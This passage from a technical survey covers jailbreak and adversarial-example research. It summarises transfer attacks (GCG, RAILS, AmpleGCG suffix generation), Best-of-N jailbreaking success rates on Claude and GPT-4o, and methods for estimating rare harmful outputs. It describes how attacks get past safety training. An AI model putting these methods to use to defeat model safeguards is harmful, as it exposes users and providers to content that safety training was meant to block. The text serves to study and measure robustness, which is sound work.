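Searching several language models together helps find prompts that transfer to other models, but gradient search is hard to use this way if the models split text into different tokens, because their gradients are hard to combine. RAILS only needs to calculate a loss for each model, so it can combine any of them. Its prompts succeeded 83% of the time on GPT-3.5 Turbo, 51% on Gemini Pro and 22% on GPT-4 Turbo, compared with 54%, 13% and 20% for GCG, which uses gradients. RAILS could try up to 20 prompts for each request, which may explain some of its lead, and all three target models are now old.

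### Descendants of open models

Companies often build products by fine-tuning an open model and keeping the new weights secret. In *One Leak Away*, Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025) tested whether the original weights still help an attacker. They fine-tuned eight open models on five datasets each, including general instructions, mathematics and programming.

GCG succeeded 47.4% of the time when it searched the fine-tuned versions of Llama-2-7B directly. Suffixes it found by searching only the original model worked on the fine-tuned versions 24.4% of the time. Across all eight model families, searching the original weights achieved between a third and a little over half the success rate of searching the fine-tuned weights directly, so fine-tuning had weakened many exploits without removing them.

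Tan and colleagues then recorded the original model's internal activations for many jailbreak prompts and trained linear classifiers on them to predict which prompts would also work after fine-tuning. Classifiers using the later layers of Llama-2-7B were right about 75% of the time or more, even for a fine-tuned version they had not encountered. A search guided by these classifiers succeeded on 69.6% of requests, more than GCG did with direct access.

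This result doesn't show that the parent's weights are more useful than the target's, because the guided search also used a different method. It evolved whole suffixes from a starting collection instead of swapping tokens by gradient, and a similar search with direct access to the target might do better still. The result does show that white-box access can help without gradients, since the guided search used only the model's activations. It also means that keeping fine-tuned weights secret offers limited protection if the parent's weights are public.

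### What the weights add

Different searches find different weaknesses, so having the weights doesn't guarantee a better measure of how easily a model fails. Ehghaghi and colleagues tested Qwen3-4B and a version of it with extra safety training. The table shows how often each attack succeeded within ten steps.

| Attack | Ordinary version | Extra safety training |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | 36% | 67% |
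| Rewriting by a language model | 98% | 75% |
| Ready-made templates | 86% | 83% |

The safety training made the model easier to attack with GCG but harder to attack with readable prompts, so an evaluator's conclusion about the training would have depended on which method they used. Ehghaghi and colleagues point out that the training used natural-language attacks, while GCG finds token sequences unlike ordinary language. That could explain why the training didn't help against GCG, but not why it made the model more vulnerable.

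Having the weights also helps in ways that don't involve gradients. People who run a model on their own hardware can query it as often as the hardware allows and read the exact score for every token. On a hosted service, the company may hide the scores, charge for each query or block a suspicious account. Cui and colleagues left the most harmful requests out of their tests on closed models, partly to reduce the risk that the providers would block them. Hundreds of thousands of GCG queries would be much harder to hide than the few dozen that the evolutionary search often needed.

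For images, the main advantage of white-box search is the gradient, which replaces up to 150,529 queries at every step. For text, the gradient made little difference when the target was a likely opening phrase, but a large difference when it was a random string. The searcher also can't use the gradient to choose a target. On Llama-2-7B, a classifier run on the model's replies helped RAILS far more than the gradient helped GCG.

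## How many exploits a model contains

If a faint change to a photograph makes a classifier label a cat as a dog, a great many slightly different changes usually will too. They could count as one exploit or billions, depending on whether we count single inputs, families of similar inputs, or underlying causes, such as a scene classifier's reliance on the colour of water. These totals can differ by dozens of orders of magnitude, and only the number of causes is close to what an engineer would mean by the number of faults.

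### Counting strings

With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are 32,000²⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, different strings of 20 tokens. Suppose a model breaks one of its rules on only one string in 10³⁰. This share is the failure density, here under a distribution that gives every string the same chance. The number of exploits is then

10⁹⁰ × 10⁻³⁰ = 10⁶⁰

Random testing would almost certainly never find one. Someone who had tried a billion strings every second since the Big Bang would have tried about 4 × 10²⁶ of them, with a chance of about 1 in 2,300 of having met a single exploit. (The density is invented for this example. Estimating real ones takes special methods.)

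Yet 10⁶⁰ exploits could come from only a few dozen faults. If the model fails whenever seven particular tokens appear in seven particular positions, whatever the other 13 tokens are, that one fault produces 32,000¹³ strings, or about 4 × 10⁵⁸. About 27 such faults would account for all 10⁶⁰. A fault that needed only six tokens would produce about 10⁶³ strings, a thousand times too many. At the other extreme, each of the 10⁶⁰ strings could work for its own reason.

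Real optimised prompts do seem to contain a lot of padding, as the experiments by Melamed and colleagues suggested.

### Thousands of suffixes for one request

A GCG search returns only the suffix with the lowest loss. *AmpleGCG* (Liao and Sun, 2024) kept every candidate the search evaluated and tried each one on the model, using 30 requests that the model was supposed to refuse. On the chat version of Llama 2, the lowest-loss suffix worked for 20% of the requests, but 77% had at least one candidate that worked. Those requests had an average of 12,321 different working suffixes each. On Vicuna-7B, the average was 46,205.

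A search on Llama 2 tested up to 256,000 candidates, and about one in twenty worked. Exploits may be common for some requests to these older models. Ciosek and colleagues found that even random suffixes succeeded on Llama-2-7B 6–8% of the time, though they used different requests and judged success differently. At a 6% success rate, nearly 10⁸⁹ of the possible 20-token suffixes would work.

Candidates from the same GCG step differ from each other by at most two tokens, so the 12,321 suffixes could belong to a few families. Liao and Sun counted distinct strings and did not sort them by how they worked.

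They then trained a language model, also called AmpleGCG, to write new suffixes on demand. The table shows how it did against Llama 2 on 100 other requests.

| Suffixes generated per request | Requests with at least one success | Average number of working suffixes |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 83% | 4.5 |
| 100 | 93% | 6.9 |
| 200 | 99% | 11.0 |
| 1,000 | 100% | 37.7 |

The number of working suffixes was still rising at 1,000. The suffixes also became less alike in spelling as the number grew, and none matched the ones GCG had found. But two suffixes with no token in common can exploit the same weakness. Liao and Sun found that when a low-loss suffix failed, the model had usually given the first word of the target reply a low probability. It began with a refusal and kept refusing. Many different suffixes may therefore succeed in the same way, by changing the first word of the reply, although Liao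 and Sun did not test this.

### The width of the region around an image

*The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) measured families of image exploits by counting how many mutually perpendicular directions lead from an image to an exploit within the perturbation budget.

Suppose an image's label changes when the image moves 1 unit of straight-line (L2) distance along the gradient, and the budget is 5 units. A change of length 5 then works if its component along the gradient is at least a fifth of its length, wherever the rest of it points. Tramèr and colleagues proved that the largest number of perpendicular directions that can each have a share α of their length along the gradient is 1/α², rounded down, provided the image has that many dimensions. Here α is 0.2, so the largest number is 1/0.2² = 25.

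With a budget of 5 for changes to the image, a simple network that reads handwritten digits could be fooled in an average of 44 independent directions per image, out of 784 dimensions. The most vulnerable images had more than 200. About 25 of the 44 also fooled a second, deeper network. Random mixtures of the directions fooled the first network 99% of the time and the second 89%, so the exploits fill a connected region rather than lying at scattered points. For a pair of convolutional networks, the type more often used on images, the average was only 15 directions, of which 2 fooled both networks.

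These figures describe how wide a weakness is, not how many weaknesses there are, because all 44 directions work by pointing partly along the same gradient. The perturbation budget was also generous. Moving a digit about 4 units towards the nearest real digit of another class was enough to change the label a simpler classifier in the same study gave it.

The 2023 paper *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* restricted attacks on ImageNet photographs to some of the possible directions. The success rate depended in a regular way on the share of all dimensions the attacker could use, so a tester could predict the rate in a small subspace from the rate in the full space.

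### One change for most photographs

A single exploit can also work on many images. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) built one pattern of pixel changes by going through a set of photographs one at a time. Whenever the current pattern failed to change a photograph's label, they added the smallest further change that would do so, then brought the pattern back within the size limit.

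A single pattern that changed each pixel value by at most 10 on the 0–255 scale changed the label of 78–94% of 50,000 ImageNet photographs not used in the search, depending on the network. For GoogLeNet, the figure was 78.9%, which could be reported as about 39,000 exploits if each photograph whose label changed is counted, or as one if only the pattern is counted.

There are also many such patterns. Going through the photographs in a different order produced a different pattern, and any two had a similarity of at most 0.1, on a scale where identical patterns score 1.

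Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed the smallest label-changing perturbation for each of many photographs and found that the perturbations lay mostly in the same small set of directions, even for very different photographs. A random pattern drawn from the 100 most important directions fooled a network called CaffeNet on 38% of new photographs, compared with 10% for a random pattern drawn from all directions. The number of shared directions is closer to a count of causes, but the researchers chose the number 100 and did not measure how many directions matter.

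### What high-dimensional geometry guarantees

Some theorists have tried to prove that exploits must exist however a model is trained. *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) uses an artificial task in which a network must classify points in 500 dimensions by whether they lie on a sphere of radius 1 or a sphere of radius 1.3 with the same centre.

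One network made no errors on 20 million random points. Gilmer and colleagues then attacked it with a version of PGD that kept each point on its original sphere, so the right answer could not change. They found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from random points on the inner sphere, where two random points are typically 1.4 apart.

The explanation is that in high dimensions nearly all of a sphere's surface lies close to its equator, wherever one draws the equator. With 500 dimensions and a radius of 1, a random point is typically about 1/√500, or 0.045, from the equator's plane. Now suppose a classifier gets 1% of the sphere wrong. The errors are farthest from everything else, on average, if they form a single round cap. But a cap that covers 1% of the surface begins only about 0.10 from the equator's plane, so most of the sphere is close to it. Any other arrangement of the errors brings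 them closer still. In general, the average distance to the nearest error can be at most roughly

Φ⁻¹(p)/√n

Here n is the number of dimensions, p is the accuracy, and Φ⁻¹(p) is how many standard deviations above the mean a point must be for a share p of a bell curve to lie below it. With 500 dimensions, an accuracy of 99% gives a distance of 2.33/√500 ≈ 0.10. Raising the accuracy to 99.9999% only doubles the distance, to 0.21.

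The theorem applies to any classifier that makes some errors on the sphere, but not to a perfect one. Gilmer and colleagues trained a simpler network that squares each coordinate (after a rotation), multiplies it by a learned coefficient and adds up the results. It is perfect if all 500 coefficients lie between about 0.59 and 1. With unlimited training data, it learned a perfect solution and had no exploits. With a million training points, it still made no errors on 20 million random points, but at least 325 of the coefficients were outside that range. On a random point, the coefficients that were too high and too low averaged out. An attacker could cause an error by moving a point towards the axis of a single bad coefficient.

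This is a rare case where the causes can be counted, because each bad coefficient is a separate misplaced part of the boundary. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) later described another method that solves the same task almost perfectly, even under attack, with a modest amount of data.

Real pictures are not spread evenly over a sphere, so Gilmer and colleagues also checked handwritten digits. They constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covered 1% of the digits, with an average distance of 6.59 from a digit to the nearest error. For an ordinary network with an error rate of 0.7%, the average distance was only 1.3. A network of similar accuracy could therefore be about five times as hard to fool without violating any geometric limit, so something other than geometry must explain the gap.

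### Classes that fill less of the space

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues proved a related theorem for images in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018). Each pixel value lies between 0 and 1, and the theorem covers any class to which the classifier assigns no more than half of all possible images. A random member of that class is either misclassified or has an exploit within a straight-line distance ε, with a probability of at least

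1 − U · exp(−2πε²)/(2πε)

U is the ratio of the class's highest density to the density of uniform noise, in which every possible image is equally likely. If the class is itself uniform noise, U is 1, and a distance of 1 gives a probability of 99.97%.

Real classes are far more concentrated, which quickly weakens the guarantee. If a class of 784-pixel images uses only half the brightness range of each pixel, evenly, then U is 2⁷⁸⁴, or about 10²³⁶, and the formula guarantees nothing until ε reaches about 9.3. Two random images from that class are typically only 5.7 apart, so an "exploit" at a distance of 9.3 could be a completely different picture. If the data lie on a thin surface within the space of all images, U is infinite. Shafahi and colleagues point out that a classifier can also escape the theorem by answering "don't know" for most of the space, though an attacker could then push ordinary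 images into that region.

The theorem also counts any nearby image that gets another label as an exploit, even if the image really does belong to another class. By this definition, a classifier that is always right would have exploits where two classes touch.

A larger image does not automatically make a classifier more vulnerable. Shafahi and colleagues enlarged digits by replacing each pixel with a block of identical pixels. They proved that doubling the width and height exactly doubles the distance needed to fool every possible classifier. The length of the image, measured in the same way, also doubles, so the relative difficulty stays the same. In their experiments, enlarged digits with 3,136 values were much harder to attack than CIFAR-10 photographs with 3,072. They attributed the difference to the greater variety of the photographs. They concluded that the question in their title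 is "ill-posed", because the answer depends on the data, the attacker's strength and the measure of distance.

Later theory has moved in the same direction. *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (2023) shows that a robust classifier can exist when the data in each class is concentrated in a small region. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a survey of deep-learning theory, concludes that the sphere result is a warning about geometry but probably doesn't explain practical exploits by itself.

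### Behaviours with a small but nonzero probability

*Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023) gives the best-known argument that exploits are inevitable in language models. According to the abstract, the argument covers any behaviour the model has some probability of showing, but the theorem requires more than a nonzero probability.

Take rudeness as the unwanted behaviour. Wolf and colleagues treat the model as a mixture of a rude component and a polite one. The rude component has a weight of α before anyone enters a prompt. Each rude sentence in the prompt is evidence that the text comes from the rude component and multiplies its odds by about e^β, where β measures how different the two components are. The model's average behaviour comes within ε of the rude component's after a prompt of

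(1/β) · (log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4)

sentences. If α is 10⁻¹⁰, β is 5 and ε is 0.01, this comes to (23.0 + 4.6 + 1.4)/5, or about six sentences. Training that made the rude component a million times rarer would add only three more.

In their proof, Wolf and colleagues build these prompts by sampling text from the rude component, and they show that such samples work with high probability. This leftover component would therefore be a single cause of a practically unlimited number of exploits, most of them readable.

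The theorem assumes that the rude component stays rude whatever comes before it, and that its sentences remain distinguishable from polite ones however long the text becomes. A model can give rude sentences a nonzero probability without meeting either assumption. Language models normally give every token some probability, so they could produce any string, including a rude sentence followed by an apology. If a model's rudeness consisted only of isolated slips like this, rude sentences in the prompt would not build up evidence for a lasting rude component.

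Nobody knows how to extract such components from a real model, so Wolf and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of Llama 2 13B to be disagreeable and used it as a stand-in. Text sampled from this copy made the original chat model disagreeable after about three sentences, as the formula predicted. The mechanism therefore seems to work for a personality trait that is common in the training data, but it may not work for behaviours that are rare there.

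Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024) reach a similar conclusion in *Mission Impossible*, using a different framework. They assume that safety training does not remove the harmful answers a model learned earlier, so their result would not apply to a method that removed them.

### Which outputs a short prompt can reach

In *What's the Magic Word?*, Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023) tested how much a short prompt can control a model's next token. For each passage of Wikipedia text, they chose a target token and searched for a prompt of up to ten tokens that, placed before the passage, would make the target the model's top choice. They used GCG to search for the longer prompts.

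The search found a prompt that made the target the most likely next token more than 97% of the time on all three models when the target was the token that really came next. It succeeded at least 85% of the time for the 75 tokens that a model considered most likely, and 46% of the time on Falcon-7b for tokens drawn at random from the whole vocabulary. Falcon-7b's vocabulary has 65,536 tokens, so for a typical passage, prompts could make any of about 30,000 different tokens the most likely to come next. When the search succeeded, unlikely targets needed hardly more prompt tokens than likely ones, and four or fewer were sometimes enough to make one of the least likely tokens the most likely.

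Few of these prompts are exploits, because the models had no rule against particular words and can have good reason to continue a text differently when the context changes. The percentages are also lower bounds, since they count only the prompts that the search found, and the stronger searches of 2026 would probably find more.

But no search could reach every long output. A model that always picks its top token gives one output per prompt, so ten-token prompts can produce at most 65,536¹⁰ outputs after a given passage. There are 65,536²⁰ possible 20-token outputs, so ten-token prompts can reach at most one in 10⁴⁸ of them, whatever the model's weights.

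### When a search finds nothing

A search may fail because the model has no exploits or because the search is weak. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) separated these explanations in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* by building test cases that they knew had a solution.

Carlini and colleagues started with text that GPT-2 nearly always continues in the same way. After "Barack", for example, the next token is almost always "Obama", but putting "The first name [" before "Barack" makes the model likely to produce a closing bracket instead. They put token sequences in front of such texts, trying either every possible sequence or a random million, and recorded the rarest continuation. They then tested whether two published attacks, ARCA and GBDA, could find any sequence that would produce it.

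ARCA solved 11.1% of the cases and GBDA 3.1%. When the attacks could use ten times as many tokens as the known solution, ARCA solved 30.6% and GBDA 9.5%.

The attacks failed even though each case had many solutions. Carlini and colleagues set the density at about one solution per million token sequences. GPT-2 has 50,257 tokens, so a two-token case has roughly 2,500 solutions among its 2.5 billion possible sequences, and a 20-token case has about 10⁸⁸ solutions. At that density, a million random guesses would find a solution 63% of the time.

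Both attacks are older than GCG, which did much better soon afterwards. In the same study, ARCA made Vicuna produce a forbidden word in at most 8% of cases, whereas GCG later made Vicuna-7B produce most of its target strings. The tasks were different, but GCG's results show that Vicuna was far from robust despite ARCA's failures.

Passing this test would not prove that a search is thorough either, because the test only covers exploits common enough to find by brute force. It cannot show whether a search would find exploits with a density of 10⁻³⁰.

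### Deciding what counts as a success

All these counts need a rule for recognising an exploit, but a chatbot's specification leaves room for disagreement about what qualifies. *Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds that any text is an allowed input, so no perturbation budget limits the set to be searched. Researchers often use another language model to judge whether an attack succeeded, but many of these judges count any reply that isn't a refusal as a success, even a harmless or useless one.

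Errors by a judge matter most when a study counts successes among very many attempts. Liao and Sun counted a suffix as working only if both a keyword check and a trained classifier flagged the reply. The classifier reportedly agreed with people 95% of the time. If it had wrongly flagged 5% of the 256,000 candidates in a search on Llama 2, it would have produced 12,800 false successes, more than the 12,321 successes Liao and Sun reported. This is a worst case, because the keyword check probably removed many such errors. But a judge accurate enough to compare two attacks may still be too inaccurate to count rare successes.

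Some successes are also trivial. Rando and colleagues give the example of a prompt that asks a model to repeat harmful text supplied by the user. The reply contains the forbidden content, but the user already had it. They note that researchers have no common standard for which prompts are valid attacks or which attacks are new. Without one, one researcher could count a thousand working prompts as a thousand exploits, while another could count the same prompts as a single exploit.

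## Estimating how rare the failures are

If a tester tries random inputs and none makes the model fail, the failure density could still be one in a million or one in a trillion. For a model that receives a billion inputs a day, one in a million means a thousand failures a day, while one in a trillion means about one failure every three years.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, gave the task of telling such numbers apart the name low probability estimation. The quantity to estimate is

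Pr[C(M(x)) = 1], with x drawn from D

Here D is a stated distribution of inputs, M is the model, and C is a test that returns 1 if the output has the property of interest. The probability that C returns 1 depends on D as well as on M. For example, a word that triggers a failure might appear in one English prompt in a million but one Spanish prompt in a thousand.

In the experiments, C checked whether a particular token was the model's top prediction for the next token. These target tokens were harmless stand-ins for failures, chosen from ordinary tokens that the model seldom predicted for those inputs.

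### What an empty sample rules out

Wu and Hilton allowed each method about 65,536 runs of the model. If a tester uses them all on random inputs and the density of failures is 10⁻⁶, the expected number of failures is 0.066, and the tester finds none 93.7% of the time. At a density of 10⁻⁹, the tester finds none 99.99% of the time. An empty sample is only about 7% more likely in the second case, so it hardly helps distinguish the two densities. It does make a density above about one in 22,000 unlikely, because at most about 5% of samples this size would then be empty.

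### Searching for failures, then correcting for the search

Importance sampling draws inputs from a different distribution, q, in which failures are more common, and then corrects for the change. If p(x) is the probability of input x under the original distribution, the failure density is the average, over inputs drawn from q, of

[p(x)/q(x)] · 1[M(x) = t]

The second factor is 1 if the model outputs the target token t and 0 otherwise. The ratio p(x)/q(x) reduces the weight of inputs that q produces more often than p does.

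For example, suppose an input is two tokens, each drawn from 1,000 equally likely ones, and the model outputs the target only for "cat piano". The density is 10⁻⁶. Now let q choose "cat" for the first position and "piano" for the second with a probability of 1/10 each. The pair comes up once in 100 draws, and its ratio is 10⁻⁶/10⁻² = 10⁻⁴. A thousand draws should contain about ten failures, which gives an estimate of

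10 × 10⁻⁴ / 1,000 = 10⁻⁶

Random sampling would need a million draws to expect even one failure.

But suppose the model also outputs the target for "lamp river", so that the true density is 2 × 10⁻⁶. This q doesn't favour the second pair, and a thousand draws have less than a 0.1% chance of including it. The estimate will therefore nearly always stay around 10⁻⁶, but if the pair does come up, it jumps to about 0.001. These large overestimates make the method correct on average, but a single run will almost certainly give an underestimate.

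Wu and Hilton used gradients to choose q in two ways. One method averages the gradient of the target's logit over many inputs and makes tokens with high averages more likely under q. It treats each position separately, so it could fail on a model that produces the target only when the last two tokens match. The other method takes a random walk through whole inputs, changing one token at a time. It proposes changes using a method adapted from GCG, and accepts or rejects each one so that the walk favours inputs that are likely under D and give the target a high logit.

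### Estimates that need no failing input

If the search finds no failing input, importance sampling returns zero. Wu and Hilton give the extreme example of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, which is a 256-bit code. No feasible search would find an input that produces a chosen hash, but the probability of that hash is easy to estimate at about 1 in 2²⁵⁶, because the hashes behave like random numbers.

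Activation extrapolation tries to apply similar reasoning to real networks. The simplest version records how far the target's logit falls below the highest logit on random inputs and fits a bell curve to the gaps. If the gap averages 10 with a standard deviation of 2, the target has the highest logit only when the gap falls to zero, five standard deviations below the average. On a bell curve, that happens about three times in ten million.

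A more elaborate version splits each activation into two parts, one along a direction that matters for the target and the other containing the rest. It then pairs every first part with every second part, turning 65,536 real activations into 4.3 billion artificial ones. Suppose the model outputs the target only when both parts are unusually large, and each is large enough in one input out of 10,000. Among 65,536 inputs, six or seven should have a large first part and six or seven a large second part, but probably none has both. About 43 of the 4.3 billion combinations would have both, which gives an estimated probability of 10⁻⁸.

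This works only if the two parts are independent. If they are never large together, the true probability is zero and the estimate is wrong. Pairing also doesn't help if the target depends on just one part. Wu and Hilton found that many more samples improved the method only up to a point, which suggests that the independence assumption was the main problem.

### Which method won

Wu and Hilton tested these methods on language models with one, two and four layers. They used eight input distributions, including hexadecimal strings, fragments of Python code and English words in random order. For each model and distribution, they ran 2³² random inputs, about 4.3 billion, to measure the true probabilities. They then tested the methods on up to 256 target tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵.

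Importance sampling had the lowest average error at every model size. The separate-position version did best on the one-layer model, and the random walk did best on the other two. Wu and Hilton think the random walk did better on the larger models because they respond more to combinations of tokens. Pairing activations came next, and the bell curve was barely better than giving every token the same estimate. On the four-layer model, the random walk's estimates were typically off by a factor of about 5, compared with 9 for pairing and 14 for a constant estimate.

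Those figures overstate how well importance sampling would work in practice. Many of its raw estimates were zero, which makes the main error measure infinite. Wu and Hilton therefore adjusted every method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which a real tester would not have.

### Many common steps instead of one rare one

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) repeated the comparison without this adjustment. It found that searches over inputs often gave estimates of zero for the rarest targets, because text can't be changed gradually toward a triggering input. The paper's method searches over activations, which can change by small amounts.

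It uses multilevel splitting, which breaks one rare event into a series of fairly common ones. Each activation gets a score, the target's logit minus the highest other logit, so the model outputs the target when the score is above zero. The method works as follows:

1. Start with 2,000 activations recorded from random inputs.
2. Set a threshold that about 40% of them reach, and discard the rest.
3. Copy the survivors until there are 2,000 again, then move each copy around at random, rejecting any move that takes its score below the threshold.
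4. Raise the threshold and repeat until it reaches zero, then multiply together the fractions that survived each round.

If 40% survive each time, 15 rounds correspond to a probability of 0.4¹⁵, or about 10⁻⁶. No single round involves anything rare.

The random moves have to favour activations that real inputs would plausibly produce, so the method relies on an assumed distribution of activations. In a test on 12 targets with hexadecimal inputs, assuming a bell curve made 11 of the estimates at least a thousand times too low, because a bell curve treats extreme activations as almost impossible. Parulekar and Liu adopted a distribution that allows more extremes, and only one of its estimates was too low by that much. The method may also count activations that no input can produce.

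The table shows average losses for the four-layer model. Lower is better, and only figures in the same column are comparable.

| Method | Original measure, after adjustment | Equal penalties, no adjustment | Underestimates penalised more, no adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling, separate positions | 1.92 | 707 | 538,000 |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 1.48 | 380 | 279,000 |
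| Pairing activations | 2.16 | 47 | 857 |
| Multilevel splitting | Not tested | 28 | 4,547 |

Without the adjustment, importance sampling drops from first to last. The ranking of the other two depends on which errors are penalized more. Pairing activations tends to overestimate, especially for the rarest targets, so it does well when underestimates are penalized more. Someone deciding whether a catastrophic failure is rare enough to accept might prefer that bias, while someone with limited time to investigate alarms might not.

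Even the probabilities used as ground truth are uncertain at this level, because at 10⁻⁹ the 4.3 billion samples contain only about four occurrences, for a standard error of about 48%. When Parulekar and Liu left out the least reliable targets, splitting no longer consistently beat pairing under equal penalties, although it kept an advantage on rare targets with more reliable counts. Splitting was also much slower, taking nearly seven minutes per target on the two-layer model, compared with just over a second for pairing.

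These tests are much simpler than the problem of estimating failures in a frontier model. The largest network tested has four layers, while even a small open chatbot such as Qwen2.5-3B has 36. The input tokens are drawn independently of one another, unlike those in real prompts, and the output is a single token, whereas a serious failure might involve thousands. Nobody has shown that the assumptions about activations hold in models as large as today's. According to Parulekar and Liu, a 2026 method from a group that included Hilton can estimate such probabilities without sampling, but so far only for untrained networks with random weights.

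### Success over repeated attempts

On larger models, researchers have made many attempts and extrapolated from the results. In a Best-of-N attack, the attacker sends up to N randomly altered versions of a request, for instance with odd capitalisation, and succeeds if any one of them works. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) found that up to 10,000 attempts per request got Claude 3.5 Sonnet to comply with 78% of the requests it was supposed to refuse, compared with 0.6% when each was sent once in plain text.

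The success rate roughly followed a power law:

−log(success rate) = a · N⁻ᵇ

Claude 3.5 Sonnet's success rate was 41% after 100 attempts and 78% after 10,000. These two points give b ≈ 0.28 and a predicted rate of about 88% after 100,000. To test such forecasts, Hughes and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 1,000 attempts and predicted the rate after 7,200 or 10,000. The average error was 4.6 percentage points, but the forecasts were consistently too low for models whose final success rates were high.

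If each attempt at a single request succeeds with probability p, the chance that all N attempts fail is (1 − p)ᴺ, which falls exponentially rather than as a power law. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) explains that the slower decline comes from averaging over requests of very different difficulty. Suppose a third of requests succeed on average once in ten attempts, a third once in 1,000 and a third once in 100,000. After 100 attempts, about 63% of requests have never succeeded, and after 10,000 attempts, 30% still have not. The easy requests succeed early, so the rest of the curve depends on the hard ones.

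The shape of the curve therefore depends on how many very hard requests there are. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) assumes that success rates follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. The share of requests that have not succeeded after N attempts then falls in proportion to N⁻ᵅ for large N. How common near-zero success rates are determines α.

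*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, September 2026) reported that, on open models with three to nine billion parameters, the exponent rose from about 0.1 after two attempts to above 2 after several hundred. Making ten times as many attempts reduces the share of unbroken requests by about a fifth at an exponent of 0.1, and by 99% at an exponent of 2.

Biroli's explanation is that the logarithms of the success rates roughly follow a bell curve, which makes extremely resistant requests rarer than a Beta distribution would. Biroli fitted both distributions to runs with up to 100 attempts per request, then used them to predict the share of requests still unbroken in runs of up to 10,000 attempts. For Qwen2.5-7B, the bell-curve version was typically off by a factor of 1.2 and the Beta version by nearly 2. The decline in the unbroken share eventually turned exponential, as other researchers had reported,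 but Biroli attributes this to the dataset's small size. With only 400 requests, the hardest one determines the curve once all the others have succeeded.

If Biroli is right, a power law fitted to early attempts makes a model look safer than it is. That would be consistent with the low forecasts that Hughes and colleagues saw for the models that were easiest to break. However, most of Biroli's experiments added noise to token embeddings, which a chatbot user cannot do. A smaller test with altered characters supported the same structure. On one model, people agreed with only 14% of the successes flagged by the main automated judge. A stricter judge changed the estimated difficulty of the requests, but the new version still gave the better forecasts.

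These curves assume that every attempt is an independent draw from the same distribution, so they don't apply to an attacker who uses each failed attempt to choose the next one, as in a GCG search.

### Forecasting the worst query

A developer may care less about the average query than about the worst one users will send. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) predicts this worst case from a small sample of queries. For each query, it measures the elicitation probability, the chance that a reply shows the unwanted behaviour. The model's output probabilities give the chance of a particular bad reply, so a query can have a measurable elicitation probability even if every reply so far has been a refusal.

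They then used the ten highest values in the sample to estimate how quickly the maximum grows. In their formula, each tenfold increase in queries divides the logarithm of the highest probability by the same factor. If the worst query in 100 has a probability of 10⁻⁶ and the worst in 1,000 has 10⁻⁴, the exponent has shrunk by a factor of 1.5. The formula then predicts exponents of about −2.7 for the worst query in 10,000 and −1.8 for the worst in 100,000, which are probabilities of 0.2% and 1.7%.

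Jones and colleagues tested this on two Claude models and their base versions, using 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. They were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a method that fitted a curve to the whole sample instead of its top ten values.

A large deployment can also produce a bad reply even if no single query is likely to cause one. If 100,000 queries each have a one-in-100,000 chance of a bad reply, the chance of at least one is 63%.

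These forecasts have been closer to real use than the work on tiny models, but they depend on stronger assumptions about the future. Jones and colleagues assumed that later queries would come from the same distribution as the sample, which would not hold for an attacker who adapts to the model. They also extrapolated by at most a factor of about 1,000, and most of their tests tracked the probability of one fixed sentence or keyword. They point out that optimisation can also mislead as a guide to risk, since it can find failures too rare ever to come up in use and miss others outside the area searched.

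### Rare inputs and rare outputs

Wu and Hilton always took the model's top-ranked token, so the only randomness was in the input. Chatbots usually choose each token at random according to its probability, so the same prompt can produce 9,999 refusals and one bad reply.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues measured this second kind of rarity in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (April 2026). They sent five open models 313 requests that the models were supposed to refuse, and used no jailbreaks. The table compares one reply, made by always choosing the most likely token, with 10,000 randomly sampled replies to the same text.

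| Model | Requests with a bad reply, one attempt | Requests with at least one bad reply in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

An automated judge decided which replies were bad, so false alarms may account for part of the last column. But the size of the increase shows why one reply per prompt is a poor test. The increase also complicates any count of exploits, because someone has to decide how often an input must produce a bad reply to qualify as one.

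Sampling 10,000 replies to every prompt takes a lot of compute, so Angell and colleagues used importance sampling. They added a steering vector to the model's activations to make bad replies common, then sampled from this altered model. They weighted each bad reply by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one, so the estimate applies to the original model. The estimates matched those from brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer replies, and 500 replies were enough to estimate a probability of around 10⁻⁴. The method requires access to the model's weights.

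Best-of-N randomizes both the prompt and the reply. With 500 attempts per request on GPT-4o, Hughes and colleagues succeeded on 56% of requests when they varied the text, but on only about 2.5% when they repeated it unchanged. Varying the prompt therefore mattered far more than resampling the reply. Sampling still had some effect, because prompts that had worked once worked again only about 20% of the time.

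Angell and colleagues had Grok-3 reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the target model. Some rewordings changed the probability of a bad reply by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Llama-3.1-8B, the probability rose from about one in 7 million to one in 700. An estimate for one wording is therefore a poor guide to other wordings of the same request. However, estimates for a random 30% of the rewordings reliably predicted the worst-case risk among the other 70%.

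## Whether exploits can be found exhaustively and removed

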